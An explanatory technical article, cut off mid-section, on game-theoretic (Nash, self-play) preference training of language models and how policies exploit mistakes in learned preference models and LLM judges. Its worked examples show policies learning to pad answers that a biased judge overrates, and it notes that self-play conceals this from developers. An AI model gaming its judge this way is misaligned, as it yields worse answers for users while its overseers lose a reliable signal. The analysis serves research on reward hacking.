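# Exploitation of pairwise preference models and LLM judges in game-theoretic training

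## What does it mean to train a language model against pairwise judgments?

Training a language model against pairwise judgments means sampling two answers to the same prompt, asking a judge which is better, and adjusting the model so that answers like the winner become more likely. This is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of development that teaches a text-predicting model to follow instructions. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests apologizing, explaining and proposing a new date. The other suggests saying you were busy, since professors have to deal with it. Most people pick the polite answer, and a training set contains many thousands of such choices.

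The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The *reference policy* is the model as it was before this training began. The *preference oracle* is the person or model that chooses between two answers during training. People are slow and expensive, so developers usually use a model. It may be a preference model, trained on past human choices, or an LLM judge, a general language model instructed to compare or grade answers. Both make mistakes, and a policy trained against either for long enough can learn to produce answers that trigger those mistakes.

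Researchers understand this problem best in training on numerical scores. Since 2023, a family of methods has replaced the score with a game between two policies, and researchers have had less time to study the problem in that setting.

### From comparisons to a score

The standard recipe begins by turning comparisons into numbers, with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the chance that a judge picks y over another answer y′ depends only on the gap between their scores:

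P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of log 9, about 2.2, gives the higher-scoring answer nine wins in ten, and a gap of log 2, about 0.7, gives it two wins in three. Chess ratings use much the same idea. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each answer's score plus some random noise and picks the answer with the higher total. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a particular skewed bell curve, the formula holds exactly.

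Developers then train a neural network, called a scalar reward model, to output r, adjusting it to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize r, usually minus a KL penalty proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy's. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward network but still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula.

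### A model that takes both answers at once

If y1 scores above y2, and y2 above y3, then y1 must score above y3. A group's majority preferences can violate this rule even when each person's preferences are consistent. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, one person ranks three answers y3, y1, y2 from best to worst, another ranks them y2, y3, y1, and a third ranks them y1, y2, y3. Two of the three people prefer y1 to y2, two prefer y2 to y3, and two prefer y3 to y1, so no assignment of scores can reproduce the majority's preferences.

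A preference model takes the prompt and both answers together and returns P(y beats y′ | x) directly, without first scoring each answer, so its preferences can form a cycle. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) established the usual approach in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They prompted a language model to choose the better of two summaries, labelled 1 and 2, converted one of its output values into a probability, and trained it on 92,820 human comparisons. At its best, it agreed with people on about 78% of held-out comparisons, against 76% for a scalar reward model of the same size. The gain was small, and it was measured on ordinary summaries, before any policy had been optimised against either model.

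### The preference game

With a preference model in hand, Munos and colleagues change the goal. There is no score left to maximise, so they ask for a policy that holds its own against every rival. Write P(π beats π′) for the average of P(y beats y′ | x) when the prompt is random, policy π supplies y and policy π′ supplies y′. The target is

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

This objective scores each candidate policy by its win rate against the rival that beats it most often, then selects the candidate with the highest score. It defines a two-player game in which each player picks a policy and receives as payoff that policy's win rate against the other player's.

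Munos and colleagues assume that the preference model is antisymmetric, meaning that P(y beats y′ | x) = 1 − P(y′ beats y | x). The two players' payoffs then always add up to one, which makes the game constant-sum. Any policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee itself more than half. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that some policy does guarantee half. When both players use that policy, neither can gain by switching, so they are at a Nash equilibrium. A real preference model may violate antisymmetry, because it receives the two answers in a particular order and its output may change when they are swapped.

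In the three-person cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. Against a rival who always plays y1, it wins half the time when it also plays y1, a third of the time when it plays y2 and two thirds of the time when it plays y3, for an average of one half. The average is the same against a rival who always plays y2 or y3. Munos and colleagues study a similar population of three camps and vary their sizes slightly. A policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward, with no penalty for drift, always gives a single answer, and small changes in the camps' sizes can switch it to a different one. The equilibrium policy shifts only slightly from a third each.

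Maximizing the average score and maximizing the win rate can favor different policies even when Bradley-Terry is exactly right. Suppose y1, y2 and y3 have scores 0, log 9 and log 2, and a constraint forces the policy to produce y1 twice as often as y2. Mixing y1 and y2 in that ratio gives the best average score, about 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always answering y3. But y3 beats the mixture with probability 50/99, because a win counts the same however large the gap in scores. Munos and colleagues point out that a strong KL penalty can create this kind of constraint, so the case is less unusual than it looks.

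The version of the game that people train on includes such a penalty. With μ for the reference policy and τ for the strength of the penalty, the payoff becomes

P_τ(π beats π′) = P(π beats π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ)

Drifting from μ lowers a player's own score and raises the opponent's by the same amount, so the game remains constant-sum. The penalty is useful because a preference model is probably most accurate on answers like those it was trained on, which tend to come from something close to μ. The original game can also have several equilibria, whereas Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one.

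### The training loop and the opponent

The loop itself is short. Draw a prompt, sample an answer y from the current policy and an answer y′ from an opponent, ask the oracle for P(y beats y′ | x), and change the policy's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(y | x) × [P(y beats y′ | x) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y | x) / μ(y | x))]

The gradient in front is the direction that makes y more likely, and the bracket sets how far to go and with which sign. Say the oracle gives y an 80% chance of winning. The first two terms come to 0.3, and y becomes more likely, unless the policy already favours y so much more than the reference does that the penalty cancels the 0.3. At the setting Munos and colleagues chose for their experiments, τ = 0.008, the log ratio would have to reach 37.5. (It sums over all the tokens of an answer, so a long answer can get there by small steps.)

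The methods differ mainly in their choice of opponent. The simplest opponent is the reference policy, which never changes. Training against it is an ordinary optimisation problem, because each answer's win rate against a fixed opponent is a single number. The resulting policy is very good at beating the model it started from, but some third policy may well beat it, and Munos and colleagues see no reason to expect otherwise.

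Another choice of opponent is the current policy itself, which is called self-play. The opponent then improves as fast as the learner. But when preferences form a cycle, the policy can move from y1 to y3 to y2 and back, circling the equilibrium without converging. Standard algorithms are guaranteed only that the average of all the policies produced during training approaches the equilibrium. Using that average would mean keeping dozens of large language models, which is unattractive.

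A moving average is meant to provide some of that benefit with fewer resources. Nash-EMA, one of two algorithms in the Munos paper, keeps a running average of the network's past parameters and uses the resulting model as the opponent. The idea comes from fictitious play, a 1950s procedure in which each player responds to the opponent's average past behaviour. Averaging parameters only approximates averaging behaviour, but the approximation has tended to work elsewhere in deep learning.

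The paper's main proposal is Nash-MD (for mirror descent), where the opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference:

log π′(y | x) = (1 − β) log π(y | x) + β log μ(y | x) + constant

Setting β to 0 gives self-play, and setting it to 1 gives the fixed reference. The constant over all possible texts can't be computed, so the implementation approximates the formula by mixing the two models one token at a time. In the idealised case, with a finite table of answers and exact updates, Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges without averaging, and that after T steps its KL distance from the equilibrium of the penalised game is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)). With the values from their own experiment, τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, the bound is still about 12.5, so it is more informative about where the process is heading than about how close a real run gets. In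 their summarisation trial, training against opponents with a modest share of the reference worked best.

### What people run in practice

Much of the later work uses self-play in a few large rounds, and a widely used example is SPPO, from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. Its starting point is a classical rule for learning in games, multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of each answer according to how often it beats the current policy π_t. SPPO approximates this by fine-tuning the new policy π so that

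log(π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)) ≈ η × (P(y beats π_t | x) − 1/2)

and the loss is the squared difference between the two sides. An answer that wins more than half the time becomes likelier, one that loses becomes rarer, and a tie changes nothing; η sets the size of the step. In the experiments the policy wrote five answers to each prompt. PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters whose outputs need not be transitive, compared them with one another, and the researchers trained on the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked. They ran three rounds on about 20,000 prompts each, and each new policy became the opponent for the next round.

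SPPO has no KL penalty to the reference policy, the model that training started from. The log ratio in its loss measures only the change from the previous round, so only the size of the steps and the number of rounds limit how far the policy can move from the starting model.

The practical version of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), another self-play method, departs even further from the game. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt it from its published description. An LLM uses a rubric to rate the policy's answers and an answer from a stronger teacher model. The procedure uses these ratings in place of win rates. It forms pairs whose ratings differ by a wide margin, mixes in some pairs from earlier rounds, and applies a DPO update. Tsai and colleagues state that this procedure doesn't inherit the convergence guarantees of the theoretical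 algorithm. A method with "Nash" in its name can therefore still learn from scores of single answers, in which case its failures are only weak evidence about pairwise oracles.

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) cites ten works that treat pairwise preference as the payoff of a game, and adds a method designed to explore answers more efficiently. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, replace the single opponent with a population of opponents. The mathematics in all of these works takes the payoff supplied by the oracle as given.

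### Overoptimization, as first measured

The worry about oracles is older in scalar-reward training, where it is called overoptimization. The training signal keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. In *Over Optimization*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model does get better at what the signal measures, even on new prompts, but the signal never quite matched what people wanted. This problem is often summarized by Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

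The classic measurement is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Tracking true quality through a whole training run takes an enormous number of human labels, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised against the proxies alone. Because querying the gold model required no human labelling, they could track the true score at every point in the optimisation.

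They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both, the proxy score climbed, while the gold score climbed with it for a while, levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and found that two short formulas fitted the curves:

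best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy. The coefficient α sets how steeply R rises at first, and β sets the strength of the later decline. R peaks at d = α / (2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, so a smaller β means a later peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and its prediction held when they then ran n up to 60,000.

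Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more comparisons helped as well, though below roughly 2,000 the proxies learned next to nothing. Gao and colleagues put the eventual decline down mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy will go on rewarding length past the point where it helps. The KL penalty turned out to be a weak remedy. It made training settle earlier, but at any given distance from the start the gold score was no better than without it, so it acted much like stopping early. (They warn that this result may depend on their settings.)

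Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the design has limits. The experiment uses a gold model in place of human labellers, so it can't capture the gap between what labellers mark and what people want. The policies also weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues cautioned that their curves might not hold for models that are.

Later work has extended these findings without overturning them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Those methods have no separate reward model, so removing the reward model does not by itself prevent overoptimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model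 and asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They conclude that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The useful KL divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling it safely requires roughly squaring that number.

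All of this concerns scalar rewards, or methods that assume them. Munos and colleagues suggested that the preference game might be different. They wrote that optimising preferences directly has "the potential to avoid reward hacking", meaning that an agent finds a way to earn a high reward without doing what its designers intended. They made the remark in their survey of earlier work and gave no argument for it, and their experiments were meant to show that the method runs on a real language model, not to test this claim. An obvious reason for doubt is that the P in the game is normally a learned model too, fitted to a finite set of comparisons as Gao's proxies were, so a policy that no rival can beat is unbeatable only according to that model. Does playing a game keep the policy from exploiting P's errors, or does the policy still exploit them in a different way?

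## Does playing a game protect a policy from the oracle's mistakes?

Playing a game protects a policy from only some of the oracle's mistakes. Mistakes about answers that no good player would give don't affect an equilibrium policy, though they can affect a policy trained on scores. But if the oracle wrongly ranks a bad answer above the best one, self-play doesn't correct the mistake. The equilibrium policy will produce the bad answer, in some cases more often than a score-trained policy would.

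Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) point out in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that an optimised policy can move systematically toward answers that the preference model overvalues, so the errors accumulate rather than cancel. Still, there are decent reasons to expect training with a game to be less vulnerable to these errors than training against a score.

### Reasons to expect protection

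Unlike a score, which has no upper limit, a win rate can't exceed 1. Suppose a flawed reward model gives good answers a score of 3, dull answers 0, and some odd string of text 50. A policy that produces the odd string on one prompt in ten and dull answers on the rest averages 5, which beats the 3 for answering well every time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the same scores give this policy a win rate of only about 14% against the one that always answers well, because it wins nearly always on a tenth of the prompts and about 5% of the time on the others. The cap doesn't help if the policy can use the odd string on every prompt.

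The cap also limits how far training can push an answer when there is a KL penalty. In the penalised game the equilibrium satisfies

π*(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x) × exp(P(y beats π* | x) / τ)

where μ is the reference policy and τ the strength of the penalty. Two answers' win rates differ by at most 1, so training can raise the odds of one answer over another by at most a factor of e^(1/τ). With a scalar reward in place of the win rate there is no such limit. But at τ = 0.008, the value in the summarisation experiments of Munos and colleagues, the limit is e^125, or about 10^54, which is hardly a tight leash.

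Developers can get whatever protection bounded payoffs provide without computing an equilibrium. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) keeps an ordinary scalar reward model, subtracts a reference answer's score from the answer's score, and applies the sigmoid function σ to the difference. This gives the Bradley-Terry probability that the answer beats the reference answer, which the paper averages over several reference answers for stability.

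The opponent that changes during training is more specific to the game. Suppose the reference policy tends to leave the last part of a question unanswered. A policy trained against it can win by adding a sentence that answers it, so training puts little pressure on the policy to improve anything else. Once the opponent also learns to add that sentence, the advantage disappears and the policy has to improve its answers in some other way to win.

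The summarisation experiments of Munos and colleagues fit this story. A separate language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the finished policies against one another. The policy trained against the fixed reference beat that reference 94% of the time, but the other trained policies did so 96% to 99% of the time. It also lost to each of them head to head, losing 79% of its comparisons with the self-play policy. However, a policy trained on an ordinary scalar reward roughly tied with self-play, winning 51% of the time. The researchers hadn't tuned each method separately and warned against using the results to rank the approaches. The experiments are evidence that training against a changing opponent works better than training against a fixed one, but they provide little evidence about whether training through a game works better than training on a scalar reward.

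A preference model can also represent judgments that no set of scores can, though it is less clear how much this matters in practice. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, examined PairRM, the small preference model used in SPPO, on real model outputs. The closest Bradley-Terry fit differed from PairRM's probabilities by about 3 percentage points on average, and 1.4% of triples of answers formed a cycle. Those cycles might reflect real disagreements among people or they might be errors, since a model flexible enough to represent one can also represent the other.

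The last argument concerns the source of the training data. Munos and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to unlimited data reproduces each answer's average win rate against the policy that wrote the dataset's answers, but not necessarily any individual comparison. Answers from a different policy would change those averages and so, in general, the rewards. A preference model's target is more stable, because the probability that a random person prefers y to y′ doesn't depend on which policy wrote them.

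They concede that this holds only in the ideal case. With finite data or an imperfect model, accuracy on a given kind of answer depends on how many examples of it the dataset contains, and for some answers there may be none (see the next section). They therefore claim only a "general expectation" that a preference model will depend less on its data than a reward model does.

### Three wrong oracles

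We can test these arguments with a small invented example. A prompt has three possible answers: A is good, B is mediocre, and C is padded with filler. In truth, A beats B 80% of the time, A beats C 90% of the time, and B beats C 70% of the time. Any reasonable method given these true rates would pick A. We instead use a learned oracle that has some of the rates wrong, and train in two ways.

One way to choose an answer is to fit a Bradley-Terry reward to equal numbers of each comparison and give the answer with the highest reward. With equal numbers, the fitted reward ranks answers by their average win rate against the other two. The other way is to play the equilibrium of the preference game, without a KL penalty. If one answer beats each of the others more than half the time (a Condorcet winner), the equilibrium is to always give that answer, because any policy that sometimes gave another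 would lose to it.

| | A over B | A over C | B over C | Reward chooses | Equilibrium plays | Equilibrium's true win rate against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | A | A | 50% |
| Case 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | C | C | 10% |
| Case 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | C | A | 50% |
| Case 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 | A | A 1/3, B 1/6, C 1/2 | 25% |

In case 1 the oracle likes padding across the board. It gives C a 60% chance against A and a 70% chance against B. The average win rates are

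- A: (0.80 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.60
- B: (0.20 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.25
- C: (0.60 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.65

so the reward picks C. The equilibrium is C as well, because according to the oracle C beats everything. A policy that always gives C really loses to A nine times in ten, but there's no opponent that could expose this, since the same oracle decides who wins. The game has bounded payoffs, a moving opponent and an expressive preference model, and none of it helps.

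In case 2 the oracle's worst mistake is about two answers that nobody should give. It thinks that C beats B 95% of the time. It also understates A's lead over both rivals, though it still has A ahead. The averages are

- A: (0.60 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.575
- B: (0.40 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.225
- C: (0.45 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.70

and the reward picks C on the strength of an imaginary rout of B. In the game, A beats both rivals, so the equilibrium is A. A sensible opponent never plays B, and C's record against B is therefore worth nothing.

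This case also supports the argument about data. Suppose the answers in the dataset come from an earlier model that writes B with probability b. Munos and colleagues prove that the reward then ranks answers by their average win rate against that model, so A's lead over C is 0.05 × (1 − b) − 0.35 × b. This is positive only when b is below 1/8, so whether the reward ranks the good answer (A) above the padded one (C) depends on how often the earlier model wrote the mediocre one (B). The equilibrium is A for any b, provided the preference model doesn't change.

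Case 3 goes the other way. The oracle has two comparisons exactly right and errs on one, giving C a 60% chance of beating A. Now there's a cycle: A beats B, B beats C, C beats A. The averages are

- A: (0.80 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.60
- B: (0.20 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.45
- C: (0.60 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.45

and the reward picks A, which is correct. A's big win over B outweighs its small, false loss to C.

The equilibrium has to mix. Call the probabilities a, b and c. The policy must break even against each answer, which means that what it gains from one component it loses on another:

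- against A: 0.1c = 0.3b, so c = 3b
- against B: 0.3a = 0.2c, so a = 2b
- against C: 0.2b = 0.1a, so a = 2b again

The ratio a : b : c is 2 : 1 : 3, which gives 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Half the answers are padded. The policy's true win rate against always answering A is

1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.25

According to the oracle, nothing beats this policy. In reality A beats it three times out of four.

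The size of the oracle's mistake hardly matters here. If the oracle gave C only a 51% chance against A, the equilibrium would play C *more* often, about 59% of the time, and the equilibrium's true win rate against A would be 26%. If the oracle gave C a 49% chance, A would be a Condorcet winner and the share of padded answers would drop from 59% to 0. The share jumps like this when a cycle appears or disappears, though a KL penalty turns the jump into a steep slope. In the three-camp example that Munos and colleagues use, the equilibrium shifts only gently because the cycle exists throughout.

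Ahmed and colleagues call it "fragile consensus" when a policy looks optimal because of margins so slim that they may be noise. They built 60 random games in which three answers beat one another in a cycle. In each game, one lead was 1.5 to 4 percentage points and the other two were 25 to 40 points. They let an adversary alter the oracle within a fixed budget. The ordinary Nash policy's worst-case payoff was about 0.03 below the best achievable. Training against the adversary closed 96% of that gap when the adversary had the same budget in training as in the test. But when the oracle was nearly right, policies trained against an adversary with too large a budget did worse than the ordinary one.

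Their method guarantees a minimum win rate for every oracle within the budget, so it helps only if the true preferences are also within the budget. They measure the distance between oracles by summing a KL divergence over pairs of answers. Reversing one of their slim leads adds about 0.003 to this distance, and the budget in the result above was 0.2. The true preferences are 0.55 from the oracle in case 3, because C's chance of beating A falls from 60% to 10%. A budget sized for sampling noise would not cover an oracle's bias toward padded answers.

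### Why a shared trick survives self-play

The hope about moving opponents was that a trick stops paying when the other side learns it. This is true, and it isn't enough.

Take just two answers, one plain and one padded, and an oracle that gives the padded one a 60% chance. Let p be the share of padded answers in the current policy. In self-play the policy's answers compete with its own, so the win rates are

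- padded: 0.5p + 0.6(1 − p)
- plain: 0.4p + 0.5(1 − p)

Both fall as padding spreads. The difference between them is always 0.1.

That difference drives the training. SPPO is based on a multiplicative-weights rule, which *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) also derives for language models. Under this rule, each round multiplies the odds of padding by e^(0.1η), however common padding already is. With η = 1, a policy that pads 1% of its answers will pad 99% of them after 92 rounds.

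By that point a padded answer wins only half the time, the same as if every answer were plain, because it is nearly always compared with another padded answer. But a plain answer would win only 40% of the time, so training makes any plain answer the policy samples less likely.

Self-play removes a trick only if the oracle prefers some other answer to it, regardless of whether people dislike the trick. If the oracle tends to favour padded answers but prefers a crisp, well-organised answer to a padded one, the policy may find crisp answers and move to them. Padding can also be displaced by an answer that exploits a worse flaw in the oracle.

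The KL penalty does little to change this at the usual strengths. Under the equilibrium formula above, training multiplies the reference policy's odds of padding by e^(0.1/τ), which is about 270,000 at τ = 0.008. Limiting that factor to 2 would require a penalty 18 times as strong, which would hold back every genuine improvement of the same size equally, because the formula uses only the win rate, not the reason for it.

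Self-play also gives developers less warning that a policy is exploiting the judge. In scalar-reward training, the proxy score rises, and developers who see it rise suspiciously fast can read the answers. A self-play policy beats itself exactly half the time, however far the padding spreads. To notice the change, developers have to compare the policy with an older model, preferably using a judge other than the one it trained on.

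### What the theorems assume about the oracle

Several theorems show that Nash training is robust in some sense, but not necessarily to the oracle's mistakes. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the self-play policies converges, assuming that the oracle is antisymmetric and that its preferences are the ones to satisfy. If the oracle is a learned preference model, their result guarantees that training finds the equilibrium of that model, which in case 1 is padding. They list uncertainty in learned preferences among the problems for future work.

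Swamy and colleagues tested one kind of error by flipping the oracle's verdicts at random. These flips don't change the equilibrium when there is a Condorcet winner. If one verdict in five is reversed, an 80% win rate becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so the policy that was ahead stays ahead. The flips do make learning harder, though. On simulated control tasks (not language), self-play matched a method with a reward model in some environments and did noticeably worse in others. Swamy and colleagues had expected self-play to do somewhat worse, because a reward model averages over many noisy verdicts and their version of self-play didn't learn one.

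A stronger result covers some systematic errors. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) had shown that if there are no ties and a Condorcet winner exists, the equilibrium is that winner. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) extend this to win rates that are distorted before the game begins, including by a learned model's errors. They prove that the equilibrium stays on the true winner, however wrong the margins are, as long as the distortion never moves a win rate across 50% and the learned model gives exactly one half when it compares an answer with itself.

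Case 2 meets only part of this condition, since the oracle reverses B and C, but the equilibrium survives because A's own comparisons are correct. Cases 1 and 3 fail the condition in comparisons that involve the best answer. A language model can give an enormous number of answers, and the best one has to beat all the others. Suppose an oracle gets the direction right 99% of the time, with independent errors. The best of 100 answers then wins all 99 of its comparisons with probability 0.99^99, or about 37%. One or two independent reversals would barely change an average over 99 comparisons. Real errors aren't independent, and many occur in near-ties, where a reversal does little harm, so the 37% is only a rough guide. Still, using the equilibrium instead of the average means more tolerance for wrong margins but less for a few wrong directions.

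Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, reach a more favourable verdict on Nash training by asking a different question. Each user in their model gets some amount of satisfaction, between 0 and 1, from each answer, and users disagree. Distortion is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by what the trained policy delivers, in the worst case. They prove that Nash training has a distortion of at most

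(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

where β measures how reliably users pick the answer they like more. At β = 5, a user who gets full satisfaction from one answer and none from the other picks correctly 99.3% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee better when there are many possible answers.

Without a limit on the KL divergence, their upper bound for a Bradley-Terry reward is the square of this, about 6.4. With a limit, the worst case grows exponentially in β. Their example resembles case 2. Most of the data are comparisons with one very common answer, so the fitted reward is accurate for that answer and inaccurate for the other two. The KL limit then forces the policy to choose between those two.

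This is a real advantage, and the theorem holds for any reference policy, any KL limit, and nearly any way of choosing which pairs to compare. But it doesn't allow for a biased judge. It assumes that every comparison comes from a user choosing, with some random error, according to that user's own satisfaction. If the comparisons come instead from an LLM judge that favors padded answers, the guarantee applies to average satisfaction as measured by that judge. The guarantee also needs a lot of data, because its error term grows with the inverse square of the probability of the rarest answer in the comparisons.

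Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, allow the oracle to be wrong in any direction. Their method leaves the model's parameters alone. It samples N answers from a base policy, asks the imperfect oracle to compare every pair, and picks an answer at random according to the equilibrium of the resulting table. The measure of success is the duality gap under people's true preferences, which for a policy π works out as twice the win rate of its toughest opponent, minus one. It is 0 at the true equilibrium and 1 for a policy that some rival always beats. They prove that, with enough samples,

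duality gap ≤ 3 × ε × C

Here ε is the oracle's root-mean-square error on pairs of answers from the base policy, and C measures how poorly the base policy covers the possible answers. The learned oracle and people's true preferences must both be antisymmetric, but the oracle may otherwise be biased in any way.

The bound is often too loose to be useful. In case 3, with a base policy that gives each answer a third of the time, ε is about 0.24 and C is 3, so the bound is 2.1, even though the gap can't exceed 1. The actual gap is 0.5, because A beats the equilibrium policy 75% of the time. In general, C equals one divided by the probability of the rarest possible answer. If that probability is one in a million, the bound is informative only when the oracle's typical error is below about 0.0000003, and most individual answers from a language model are far rarer than one in a million. Better analysis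 can't remove the dependence on ε × C in general, because Hosseini and colleagues construct problems where the gap grows in proportion to it. An oracle that is nearly perfect on the answers a policy usually gives can still be badly wrong about the ones it hardly ever gives, and training can make those answers common.

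## What happens with answers the preference data never covered?

A preference model returns a probability for any two answers, even ones unlike anything in its data. For those, the probability is little better than a guess, and training steers the policy toward whatever the model overrates. The standard remedy is pessimism, which means assuming the worst that the data allow. Pessimism works well with scores but can backfire with comparisons. In one three-answer example, it leads to a policy that gives half its probability to an answer nobody evaluated.

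*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes learned preference models as only locally accurate, meaning that they do well on answers like those in their dataset and often poorly on others. Scalar reward models have the same weakness, but in a game the opponent's answers change too. Suppose a dataset has 92,820 comparisons, as the one from Munos and colleagues did, and 1% of its answers are long bulleted lists. If the two answers in each pair are independent, about 1,850 comparisons include a list, but only about nine compare one list with another. Once self-play has moved both players to lists, the preference model mostly has to compare lists with lists, and those nine comparisons are its only direct evidence. A scalar reward model can use all 1,850, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer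 a single score that must fit every comparison it appears in.

### The answer nobody compared

The three-answer example, which has no KL penalty, comes from Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*. The data establish beyond doubt that y1 always beats y2. Nobody compared y3 with either answer, so its chance of beating y1 or y2 could be anything from 0 to 1. The sensible choice is y1.

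The pessimistic version of the preference game judges a policy by its worst case, over both the opponent and the unknown probabilities:

max over π of min over π′ of min over plausible P of P(π beats π′)

Here are the worst-case win rates of three policies against each answer the opponent could give. The last two columns show each policy's guaranteed win rate, first against any opponent and then against one that never plays y3.

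| Policy | Against y1 | Against y2 | Against y3 | Guaranteed | Guaranteed without y3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always y1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always y3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Half y1, half y3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Always answering y1 guarantees nothing, because the opponent could play y3, and the data doesn't rule out that y3 always beats y1. Always answering y3 also guarantees nothing, because y1 might always beat y3. Answering each half the time guarantees a win rate of 1/4, and no policy does better. If a policy answers y1 with probability a and y3 with probability c, an opponent that always plays y1 can limit it to a/2 in the worst case, where the policy scores only when y1 ties with itself. An opponent that always plays y3 can likewise limit it to c/2. Since a + c is at most 1, the smaller of a/2 and c/2 is at most 1/4, and it reaches 1/4 only when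 a = c = 1/2.

The pessimistic equilibrium therefore puts probability 1/2 on y3, and the value of the game is 0.25. The policy hedges between the two worst cases that produce this value, which contradict each other because y3 always beats y1 in one and always loses to y1 in the other.

A pessimistic method that uses rewards can give y3 a low score without changing y1's score, so the policy avoids y3. But with pairwise preferences, assuming that y3 does badly against y1 also means assuming that y1 does well against y3, so no value for the probability that y3 beats y1 is cautious about both answers.

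The hedge can be expensive. If y1 really beats y3 with probability γ, a policy that always answers y1 beats the half-and-half policy with probability 1/4 + γ/2, which is 75% when γ = 1. (Gupta and colleagues print 1/2 + γ/2, but when both policies answer y1 they tie, and that contributes only a quarter.)

### Keeping the opponent on familiar ground

Gupta and colleagues fix the example by forbidding the opponent to play y3. Always answering y1 then guarantees one half, as the last column of the table shows. The policy may still answer y3 but gains nothing by doing so, because in the worst case y3 loses to both of the opponent's remaining answers.

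For language models they need a broader definition of familiar, because no dataset contains more than a sliver of the possible texts. They begin with a set of plausible preference models, namely all those that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, with enough slack that the set includes the true preferences. Two numbers then describe what the data leave open:

- ε is a limit on how much any two plausible models disagree, on average, about pairs of answers from the policy that wrote the data. It is a difference in probability, so ε = 0.01 means one percentage point.
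- C is a limit on how much that disagreement can grow elsewhere. Policies count as covered if, on pairs of answers from any two of them, the mean squared disagreement is at most C times what it is on pairs from the data policy.

A policy qualifies if it makes no answer more than √C times as likely as the data policy does. The bound uses a square root because both players can move away from the data policy. If each doubles the probability of an unusual answer, comparisons between two such answers become four times as common.

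The restricted pessimistic equilibrium then satisfies, for every covered rival π′,

P(π beats π′) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(Cε)

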